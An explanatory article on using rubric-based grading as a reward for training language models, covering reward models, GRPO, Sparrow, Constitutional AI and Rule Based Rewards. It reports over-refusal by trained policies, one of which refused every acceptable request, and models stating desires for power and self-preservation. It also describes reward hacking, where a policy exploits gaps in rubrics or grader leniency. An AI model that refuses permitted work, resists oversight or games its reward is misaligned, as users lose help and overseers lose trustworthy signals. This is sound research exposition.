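# Rubric-Based Grading as a Reward Signal: Splitting Judgements into Criteria and Applying Each Rule Faithfully

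## Rubrics, preference labels and reward: the basic terms

Rubric-based grading scores a language model's responses against a written list of requirements. A grader, usually another language model but sometimes a person, decides whether the response satisfies each requirement, and a formula combines those decisions into one number. Developers use this number to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. In training, the number serves as a reward, which the model learns to increase. Early forms of training on rule-by-rule judgements date from 2022, but the practice spread in late 2024 and 2025. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) says that technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers, point to rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though companies often document this only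 in part.

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and developers then train it further to answer people usefully. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can check the result, and training can reward correct results directly. Most requests can't be checked this way. Suppose a user writes that their father, who is 70 and takes warfarin (a drug that slows blood clotting), has had a nosebleed for 30 minutes. Many answers would be acceptable and many would be bad, but there is no answer key or program to separate them, so training has to rely on somebody's judgement.

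### Preference labels and reward models

The usual way to collect judgements is to have a labeller read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Suppose one response to the nosebleed question explains how to pinch the nose but never mentions getting help, while the other tells the father to go to an emergency department at once, gives no first aid, and fills the rest with reassurance. The labeller probably picks the second. That choice is a preference label. It is also a holistic label, because it records one overall judgement that isn't split into parts. The intuition behind this method, which Lambert (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

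A preference label shows only that the labeller judged one response better than a particular alternative, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces ask for the strength of the preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. The labeller's reason usually isn't recorded either. They may have liked the advice, or merely the length or formatting, both of which Lambert lists among the known biases of preference data.

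Labels exist only for pairs that somebody has compared, whereas training needs a score for every new response. A reward model fills the gap. It is a language model with a small extra output layer, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that assumes each item has a hidden positive strength. A judge then picks A over B with probability

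P(A beats B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)).

If each strength is the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A response's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance. With a one-point gap, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and with a three-point gap it has a 95% chance.

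Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. If the reward model scores the chosen emergency-department response one point above the rejected nose-pinching response, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores it one point below, the loss is 1.31. Lowering the average loss over a large set of pairs raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones. The resulting score predicts overall approval but doesn't show which qualities of the response earned it.

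### Reinforcing the better responses

Reinforcement learning can begin once there is a source of scores. The model in training, called the policy, writes responses and receives a reward for each. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Much of the work on rubric rewards uses the algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced.

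In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response receives a reward. To calculate a response's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from that response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes every word of the response somewhat more likely in future, and a negative advantage makes every word less likely. The algorithm caps how far a single update can move the probabilities and penalises the policy for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

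A reward therefore matters only relative to the rewards of the other responses in its group. Adding ten points to every response's reward would change nothing, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response earns the same reward. So the scoring has to distinguish between a few responses to one prompt, which all come from the same model and are often similar. This is harder than telling a strong model from a weak one over a whole test set.

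GRPO works with any source of reward, whether a reward model, an answer checker or a rubric.

### Holistic and analytic scoring

Examiners had to choose between one overall judgement and many small ones long before language models were trained. In holistic scoring, a reader gives an essay a single mark for its overall quality. British researchers tested a version of this in the 1930s, with ten teachers marking each essay. In analytic scoring, the reader separately judges each criterion, such as ideas, organisation and punctuation, and adds up the results. Holistic scoring is quicker, but analytic scoring shows students where their essays fell short, which a single mark like "3 out of 4" does not.

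Both holistic and analytic scoring have known problems. When equally knowledgeable readers relied on their own sense of quality, they gave widely different marks to the same essays, so holistic schemes introduced joint training for readers and had at least two of them mark each piece. Analytic schemes treat the criteria as independent, but a reader's mark on one criterion tends to influence the marks on others. Analytic schemes also leave out some criteria. When researchers asked a group of college writing teachers for their criteria, the teachers named 124, too many for any practical scoring sheet.

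A middle way is for readers to keep the list of criteria in mind but give one final mark without using a formula. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards, calls the close counterpart in model graders "implicit aggregation", where the grader sees the whole checklist and returns one score. It contrasts this with "explicit aggregation", where the grader scores each criterion separately and a formula combines the scores.

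Strictly speaking, a rubric in education describes what work looks like at each of several quality levels, and a list of yes-or-no items is a checklist. Machine-learning researchers call both rubrics. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) keep the terms "holistic" and "analytic" and add "atomic" for rubrics that reduce each criterion to a minimal statement, so the grader judges whether the work meets it, not how well. They treat holistic rubrics as a precursor of rubric-based evaluation.

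### A rubric for the nosebleed question

An atomic rubric for the father's nosebleed, invented here for illustration and not as medical guidance, might have five criteria. Each criterion is one named requirement, and its weight is the number of points it is worth. The grader's decision on a criterion is a verdict, either "met" or "not met". A negative weight marks something the response should avoid, so a verdict of "met" on that criterion counts against the response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup in its experiments, with a list of weighted criteria for each prompt and a 0 or 1 from the grader for each criterion.

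The table shows correct verdicts on four possible responses. B is the nose-pinching response from the labeller's pair, and C is the one that sends the father to the emergency department.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells them to seek urgent care now | +10 | met | not met | met | met |
| Says to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose | +5 | met | met | not met | met |
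| Mentions that warfarin increases bleeding | +3 | met | met | not met | met |
| Tells them to stop warfarin without medical advice | −8 | not met | not met | not met | met |
| Stays under 150 words | +2 | not met | met | not met | met |
| Total | | 18 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The totals are plain sums, the simplest form of aggregation. In practice, researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. If these four responses formed a GRPO group, the average total would be 12.5 and the advantages would be about +1.7 for A, −0.2 for D, and −0.8 for both B and C. Training would make A more likely and the other three less likely.

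Rubrics in use are often longer and less tidy. Lambert reproduces one with ten criteria, for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The criteria have tags instead of numerical weights. "Exactly five distinct artifacts" is a hard rule that anyone could check by counting, while engaging language that stimulates curiosity is a "principle", and two careful readers might well disagree about whether a response meets it.

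The grader used in training is nearly always a model because so many verdicts are needed. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each and five criteria, one pass through the data requires 200,000 verdicts. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Longer rubrics cost more to apply. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that grading the full list takes more requests to the grader as the number of criteria grows. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Bias is arguably worse than noise in a reward, because random errors tend to average out over many updates, while an error that recurs every time pushes the policy steadily in one direction.

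### Coverage, rule fidelity and aggregation

A rubric score can be wrong for three different reasons, and the number alone does not reveal which.

The rubric may lack a criterion. A response could meet every requirement in the nosebleed rubric, avoid the dangerous instruction, and still describe warfarin as an antibiotic. With no mistake in grading or addition, it would earn the full 20 points, because none of the five criteria concerns factual accuracy. This is a failure of coverage, which is the share of what matters about a response that the criteria mention.

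The grader may misapply a criterion that is in the rubric. Suppose a response says that if the bleeding carries on, the family might think about seeing a doctor. This does not meet the criterion, which requires telling them to seek urgent care now. A lenient grader who marks it "met" wrongly awards ten points, half of the total available. Graders can also wrongly deduct points. "Do not stop the warfarin unless a doctor tells you to" is safe advice, but a grader who attends only to the topic may match it to the fourth criterion and take away eight points. Rule fidelity is the degree to which verdicts agree with what the text of each criterion requires. This definition assumes that the text is clear enough to determine the verdict, which is not always true. For example, it is arguable whether "phone your doctor within the hour" counts as urgent care now.

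Even when the list of criteria is complete and every verdict is correct, combining the verdicts into a score may go wrong. B and C tie at 10 points because first aid, a remark about warfarin and brevity are together worth as many points as sending a bleeding man to hospital. Yazdani and colleagues describe the general problem, that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that, in training, a response that misses a critical criterion can win back the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. The labeller who compared B with C directly had no trouble choosing between them. A worse error is that D outscores C even though it tells the family to stop an essential drug.

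Aggregation problems can come from the weights or the formula, which *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats as separate choices. Raising urgent care from 10 points to 15 would break the tie between B and C, but D would still beat C by 17 to 15. Putting C ahead at the original weights would require either a penalty of more than ten points for the warfarin instruction or a different formula, such as one that gives zero to any response containing that instruction.

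Experimenters tell these faults apart by changing one component and keeping the rest fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues score the same responses with the same rubrics and formula, once with the grader used in training and once with a panel of three stronger models, so any gap between the scores comes from the grader. They also compare strong graders that use the rubric with strong judges that work without one, and attribute disagreement to the rubric's design. That comparison cannot separate coverage from aggregation, since a complete list of criteria with badly chosen weights would also diverge from an overall judgement. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* isolates aggregation by fixing the criteria and training algorithm and varying only how the verdicts are combined.

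The distinction matters most when the score becomes a reward, because a policy can gain from any of the three faults, which is called reward hacking. Each fault needs a different fix. A stricter grader would remove the ten points of false credit, but the response that calls warfarin an antibiotic would still earn 20 out of 20.

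## Early systems that judged one rule at a time

Between 2022 and 2024, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a method for training chat models with short written rules, mainly to prevent harmful responses. DeepMind asked people whether a model had broken a particular rule. Anthropic gave a model a written principle and had it choose between two responses. OpenAI had a model check a list of small statements about each response and used the results directly in the reward, which makes its method the closest precursor of today's rubric rewards.

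### Sparrow: one rule per conversation

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, an agent that answers factual questions in conversation. DeepMind built it on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and they divided these goals into 23 rules. Some forbid a kind of harm, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Others cover ordinary competence, such as staying on topic. The base model rarely produced harmful language unless users provoked it, so the researchers worked from published classifications of such language rather than from the model's own failures. A legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. Each rule had to be short and make sense on its own, because a rater might face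 a different one in every conversation.

Raters did two jobs. In the first, adversarial probing, a rater saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded the "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow". They collected 14,576 dialogues this way. In the second job, raters read several possible replies and picked the best, which is an ordinary holistic label.

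Each job supplied data for a different kind of reward model. The preference reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. The rule reward model receives a dialogue, the text of one rule and the question of whether Sparrow followed it, and returns the probability that the answer is yes. Since the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all 23 rules, and it can reuse most of its computation when only the rule changes. It is an early model grader, though it was trained on human verdicts.

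The reward in reinforcement learning was, in outline,

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting,

after the researchers had rescaled the preference and rule scores to comparable ranges. Sparrow could also write eight candidate replies and show the user the best. For that choice the researchers multiplied a preference term by the geometric mean of the rule probabilities. The two formulas treat a single violation differently. Suppose the rule model gives 22 rules a 0.99 probability of having been followed, and gives the last one 0.01. The ordinary average, before rescaling, is still 0.95, while the geometric mean falls to 0.81. Averaging over a long list makes it cheap to break one rule outright, much as the extra points in the nosebleed rubric made it cheap to recommend stopping warfarin.

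Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When the researchers trained on preference rewards alone, people liked the responses more, but the model broke more rules. Even the combined reward did not improve results on several rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect several causes. They had gathered less data on some of these rules to protect raters' well-being, and Sparrow often found web pages that supported the forbidden answer. Many of the people who labelled preferences had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

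### Specific rules against a general harm rule

Glaese and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask about threats, insults and financial advice separately instead of just asking whether a reply is harmful. They used 1,078 dialogues with a version of Chinchilla that had a prompt but no further training. In about half of the dialogues, the rater probed for a violation of one specific harm rule. In the rest, the rater probed a general rule against statements that "could be considered harmful", with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged the dialogues against every rule, with two raters for each rule and no rater judging more than five rules per dialogue.

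The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. To compare the specific harm rules with the general one, the researchers merged each rater's specific verdicts into a single answer on whether the model had broken any of those rules. Alpha was 0.53 for the merged answer and 0.37 for the general rule on the same dialogues. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, don't quite overlap. If raters found a violation in a fifth of dialogues, two raters answering at random at that rate would disagree on 32% of dialogues. An alpha of 0.37 would then mean they disagreed on about 20%, and an alpha of 0.53 on about 15%.

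Specific rules helped, but raters still disagreed often, especially about subtle rules such as the ban on microaggressions (slight, indirect expressions of bias). Even when two raters agree, they may not have applied a rule faithfully, since both can misread it in the same way.

Splitting the question by rule also helped the classifiers. The researchers took the 538 dialogues that probed specific rules, kept 30% for testing, and trained two models to detect whether any rule had been broken. One was trained with only a safe or unsafe label for each dialogue. The other was trained with the text of each rule and a separate verdict for it, and its score for a dialogue was the highest violation probability across the rules. The researchers compared the two by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violating dialogue above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of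 0.5.

| Training data | Classifier given each rule | General safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier given the rules, trained on half the data, beat the general one trained on all of it. Needing fewer examples is useful when collecting each one exposes someone to abusive text. However, some of the gap may come from the classifiers' designs, since the rule classifier output a text answer to a question while the general one used a separate output layer. The test set also had only about 160 dialogues.

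The general rule caught harms that no specific rule covered in at least 19 of the 566 dialogues that probed it, or about 3%. All of them involved either misinformation or information hazards, such as disclosing sensitive information. Without the general question, a score built from the specific rules would have passed these dialogues as harmless. The figure is a minimum, and it comes from people trying to cause trouble, so it doesn't estimate how often such harms occur in ordinary use. But it is a good reason to keep asking the general question even though raters agree less about it. Low agreement is a serious defect in a reward, but it matters much less in a search for missing rules, where somebody can read the flagged dialogues and write a new rule if one is needed. The general rule was one of Sparrow's 23, although the researchers had added it for this experiment.

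Glaese and colleagues thought the approach would need more work to scale. They expected hundreds or thousands of rules to require a different model design, and people can keep only a handful in mind at once.

### Constitutional AI: a principle for each comparison

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judges of harmlessness with a language model. The "constitution" is a set of 16 written principles, many of them overlapping, which Bai and colleagues say they chose in an ad hoc way for research. In training, the model first criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers under principles drawn at random. The preference labels come next, in four steps.

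1. The model writes two responses to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content.
2. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options A and B. One principle asks which response is less harmful and which one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.
3. The researchers read off the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the letters A and B. If these come to 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, the label records an 80% preference for A.
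4. They train a preference model (another name for a reward model) on 182,831 of these comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and use its score as the reward.

The fractional labels in step 3 worked much better than rounding each choice to 0 or 1. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were all close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

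A principle here guides a choice between two responses, whereas a rule in Sparrow called for a verdict on one dialogue. The resulting label is holistic, even though it comes from a written criterion. Each pair is judged against a single principle, and the preference model then combines all the choices into one score. Although the principles are easy to read, their effect is hard to trace. *C3AI* (2025) noted that still nobody had investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

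The method worked overall. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than ones trained on human harmlessness labels, and the models rarely evaded sensitive questions. In the rewriting stage, using more principles did not raise harmlessness scores, although Bai and colleagues thought it made the responses more varied. In the comparison stage, drawing from 16 principles produced a more robust preference model than reusing one. Long training also produced odd habits, such as telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

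### How far one general principle replaced a list

If extra principles add so little, one may be enough. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested a constitution that says, roughly, to do what is best for humanity. The principle had nine versions, and the researchers drew one at random for each comparison. They compared this constitution with specific principles, four for each of five traits in a model: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication; a taste for risk; and insistence on having its own identity.

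In the most controlled version of the test, the two preference models learned from the same questions and response pairs, and only the principles used to label the pairs differed. The researchers measured how often each model scored a harmless answer above a risky one. The model trained with the general principle came close to the one trained with specific principles on some traits. It did worst on self-identity, where it favoured the harmless answer just under 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has only a tenuous connection to what is good for humanity, which would make it hard for a grader to infer from the general principle.

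The researchers trained preference models ranging from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters, and on these traits the general principle seemed effective only at the largest size. That threshold is specific to the models of 2023, but the usefulness of a vague principle still depends on how well the grader can infer what it implies.

General principles sometimes did better than expected. A large preference model trained on a broader set of questions, with no labels aimed at ordinary harmful content, identified such content better than a model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers used it as a reward with human helpfulness data mixed in, crowdworkers found the trained policy nearly as harmless as one trained with the original constitution. The policy also stated less desire for power or survival. Without the helpfulness data, the policy became evasive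 after about 250 training steps.

Kundu and colleagues still see a need for lists of rules, because specific principles gave finer control over particular harms, while the general principle leaves interpretation to the model. They expect that interpretation to vary with culture, language and era, and warn that the resulting failures may be hard to predict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model's interpretation may favour views that are common in its training data, and that developers may struggle to notice this before release. "Best for humanity" also seldom determines a verdict, which makes it hard to check whether a grader has applied it faithfully.

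### Rule Based Rewards: from small statements to a fitted reward

OpenAI instead used more detailed rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model too much discretion when a company has a detailed policy on what to refuse and in what tone. Their method assumes such a policy exists and sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those that need a sympathetic refusal, such as messages about self-harm.

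The researchers reduced the policy to 21 propositions, yes-or-no statements about a response that serve as criteria. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, states that the model can't comply, or criticises the user.

Ranking rules specify, for each kind of request, which combinations of propositions make a response ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical or disallowed. The rules vary by request because whether a proposition is desirable depends on context. An apology, for example, belongs in a refusal but not in a recipe. When a user asks for malicious code, a brief apology with a clear refusal is ideal, the same refusal with a lecture ranks lower, and working code ranks lowest.

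**Grader probabilities.** A language model reads the response, one proposition and a few worked examples, then answers yes or no to whether the proposition is true of the response. The researchers keep the probability of "yes" instead of rounding it to 0 or 1. They also multiply the relevant probabilities together to estimate how likely the response is to belong to each category, such as ideal or unacceptable. Together, these probabilities give each response 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of request.

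To refine the grader's instructions, the researchers hand-labelled every relevant proposition for 518 responses, compared the grader's answers with their own, and rewrote the instructions where the grader was wrong. This was the main human labelling the method needed, compared with more than 14,000 dialogues for Sparrow.

**The fitted reward.** The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

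total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The weights come from fitting. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses of deliberately different quality, and the ranking rules put them in order. For every pair in which response *a* should beat response *b*, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total(b) − total(a)),

which reaches zero only when *a* leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to some malicious code and 0.5 to a polite refusal. With all weights at zero, the loss is 2.5. If the weights take 1.5 from the code and add 1.5 to the refusal, the totals become 0.5 and 2.0, and the loss is zero. Fitting with the helpfulness score already in the sum makes the safety term large enough to overrule it where the policy requires, and gives no incentive to go much further. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop,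 and about 300 prompts per kind of request were enough. When the researchers set the weights by hand, the policy generally refused more harmless requests, although some settings made it safer.

All this depends on the grader judging the propositions correctly. Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes, the largest about the size of GPT-4.

| Grader | Approximate training compute, relative to the largest | Average accuracy on propositions |
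|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest grader did worse than chance. The largest scored 99.6% on threatening language but only 82.9% on whether a response fully complied with the request, which takes more judgement than spotting a phrase. These figures may overstate the graders' accuracy, because the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same labelled set. Policies trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones but refused more harmless requests.

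### What the F1 of 97.1 measures

The main result of Rule Based Rewards is an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety labels. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of responses free of disallowed content and the share of acceptable requests that the model didn't refuse, rather than the usual precision and recall. Both scores are based on judgements by researchers who didn't know which model wrote each response.

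| Training | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human-label baseline was the safest of the three models, but it had the lowest F1 because it refused about 15% of acceptable requests. Someone who cares more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer it. Its F1 was lower than even that of the model with no safety training, probably because only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a firm refusal. The rules did improve safety, though somewhat less than the human labels did. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, an outside safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated 85.7% of responses safe for the model with no safety training, 95.2% for Rule Based Rewards, and 98.8% for human labels.

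The labels were flawed even though the annotators knew the policy well and had detailed instructions. They collected four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7, but only about a third of the acceptable requests had a refusal among the four for them to mark down. The reward model's training data therefore contained roughly three times as many refusals rated well as refusals rated badly, and the model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers. The first policy trained on it refused every acceptable request in the test. Mu and colleagues then swapped a refusal into the data for each acceptable request and trained again, and the 91.7 figure comes from this second version.

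The policy's meaning got lost as it passed from instructions to examples to reward model, which could have happened even if every rating was correct. The problem showed only after training. A rule-based reward skips those steps, since the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the model produces one. Some labels were also bad. In one experiment, annotators rating replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

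The comparison doesn't show that splitting a judgement into rules helped, because the Rule Based Rewards model differed from the baseline in other ways too. It was graded by a model, used no reward model for safety, and learned from synthetic example answers. Refusals are also well suited to this method. Mu and colleagues concede that a good essay is much harder to reduce to propositions, and suggest leaving qualities such as overall coherence to human preference data.

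### What later work kept and dropped

Later researchers mostly kept OpenAI's arrangement, in which a model grades each criterion and the results go directly into the reward, but they dropped the fixed list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses weighted criteria specific to each prompt, which extends the method well beyond safety. For example, a rubric for a question about nosebleeds can check whether the answer says to lean forward, which a list shared by all prompts would not cover. The paper treats checking a known answer as the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

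Later systems mostly dropped the fitted weights too, and used preset points like those in the nosebleed rubric. The standard formula, as *RAR^2* (2026) sets it out, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, so response A would score 18/20, or 0.9. Yazdani and colleagues have since used fitting in another form, with a statistical model that infers quality from the pattern of verdicts.

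General principles now serve mainly as a source of criteria. Shan and Shao describe them as setting the range of plausible rubrics, from which a generator produces one for each prompt. Writing rubrics separately can give two prompts conflicting standards, a problem that Sparrow's shared rules avoided. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for training search agents, partly returns to shared criteria by merging the rubrics drafted for individual queries into a common store and retiring the outdated ones as training proceeds.

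## How the criteria are written

When every prompt has its own rubric, a training set of a few thousand prompts needs tens of thousands of criteria. Doctors, scientists and paid annotators have written some of these, but the work is slow, and most recent methods use a language model instead. Depending on the method, the model may work from a reference answer, a pair of responses, or an answer designed to cheat the rubric. The requirements for a usable criterion are mostly the same across methods.

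### What makes a criterion usable

A criterion should test one thing. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, warn against combining two facts in one criterion, such as requiring a response to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms in office. If a response gets only the first part right, the grader has to decide how to score it. The nosebleed rubric has the same flaw, since "lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose" is two instructions.

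The grader should also be able to judge a criterion without looking anything up. A criterion should say "mentions that the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "mentions the capital city of Canada", which leaves the grader to supply the answer. The grader in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has little else to go on, because it is given only the response and one criterion, without the user's prompt. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, also records whether a response must state a point outright or may imply it, which graders might otherwise decide differently.

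A useful criterion separates good responses from bad ones. A criterion that every response in a GRPO group meets has no effect on training. Shen and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of the criteria. It is worse when weak responses meet a criterion more often than strong ones. Tkachenko and colleagues check for this with a "strong–weak edge":

edge = share of a stronger model's responses that meet the criterion − share of a weaker model's responses that meet it.

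They delete criteria with an edge below −0.1. They also advise leaving out basic criteria that any existing model would pass, which saves grading costs but is risky in training. If no current response tells the father to stop taking warfarin, the penalty for that advice has no effect on the policy now, but without the penalty, nothing in the reward would discourage the policy from drifting towards that advice later.

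Criteria should not repeat one another. A rubric that includes both "tells them to seek urgent care now" and "says to see a doctor without delay" penalizes one omission twice. For this reason, *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) tells its expert writers to put each fact in exactly one criterion.

Shen and colleagues also show mathematically why repetition is wasteful. They treat each criterion as a slightly informative vote on which of two responses is better, and derive an upper bound on the chance that the combined vote is wrong. Suppose there are *m* equally informative criteria with equal weights, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The bound then falls exponentially with

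m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

which acts as the number of independent votes. With no correlation, 20 criteria count as 20 votes. With a correlation of 0.3 they count as about three, and ten more criteria would add only a tenth of a vote.

### Splitting a vague criterion

Suppose a first draft of the nosebleed rubric gave five points for "gives good first aid". Two careful graders could easily disagree about that. The writer might replace it with three narrower criteria, again for illustration and not as medical guidance:

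- Says to lean forward.
- Says to pinch the soft part of the nose.
- Says to keep pinching for at least ten minutes without letting go.

These three criteria are much easier to check, but they leave out the timing and emphasis that the vague criterion also covered. The father takes warfarin and has already bled for 30 minutes, so the family should give first aid while getting help. A response could give all three instructions, then tell the family to keep trying them for another hour before calling anyone. It would meet all three criteria, though few doctors would call it good first aid. A fourth criterion could cover timing, but only if the writer thought of the problem. Splitting a criterion can also shift the balance of points. If each new criterion keeps the original five points, first aid is now worth 15, more than the ten for urgent care.

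Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's preferences criteria can capture. They gathered 2.8 million texts along with real judgements of them, such as upvotes on short stories and conference decisions on papers. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared a model that had access to the full text with one that had only the text's scores on a set of criteria, some of which a program could check. They calculated the share of predictable preference that the criteria captured as

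share = (AUC from criteria − 0.5) / (AUC from full text − 0.5),

where 0.5 is the AUC of guessing. The share was at least 85% in coding, mathematics, law and journalism overall, though lower on some individual tasks. On upvotes for short stories, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792, a share of 57%.

Writing more criteria did little to close that gap. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the researchers' estimated ceiling of 0.668. After allowing for undiscovered criteria and for features unrelated to quality, they estimated the share that the criteria missed at 34% to 43%. Annotators who read texts with large gaps often found them clear, surprising or novel, qualities they could name but had trouble spelling out. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the gap is unspoken knowledge, only that the other explanations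 they tested didn't account for it. The quality of medical advice is probably easier to put into words than the appeal of a story, but even a well-designed rubric for a short story could miss much of what readers like.

### Experts and reference answers

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has become a standard source of expert-written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports that physicians wrote about 48,000 of them for 5,000 conversations. The criteria are specific to each conversation and weighted by clinical importance. Tkachenko and colleagues point out that collections like this can require hundreds of physicians or bankers.

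A cheaper option is to have a model derive the criteria from a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o read each question with its reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The resulting rubrics cover about 40,000 medical and scientific questions and have an average of 7.5 criteria each.

One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents, and the model made that figure an essential criterion. A grader can then check the dose without knowing any medicine, but if the reference answer is wrong, the rubric rewards the error. Another question is about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect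 solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence about boric acid, so the model had to find most of its seven criteria elsewhere. One of them gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers work, so a response that treats the word as real could score higher than one that questions it.

The researchers compared sources of criteria by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on another 1,000 using the physicians' rubrics.

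| Basis of the reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| No rubric, response compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| No rubric, overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |

The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' own, even though the test used physicians' criteria. The 1.1-point lead probably means little, because a separate comparison in the paper gives 37.2% for what appears to be the same kind of model-written rubric. The reference answers made a bigger difference. Rubrics written without them barely beat a grader that had the reference answer but no rubric. A better rubric writer can make up some of the loss, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers reached 34.2%. In all three rubric runs, the grader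 read the whole list of criteria and gave one rating, so the experiment compares the content of the rubrics and doesn't test criterion-by-criterion grading.

Generic rubrics did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The generic rubrics used one fixed list of criteria, such as "response is concise", which missed what particular questions required and common mistakes in answering them. The list also weighted every criterion equally, which may explain part of the difference.

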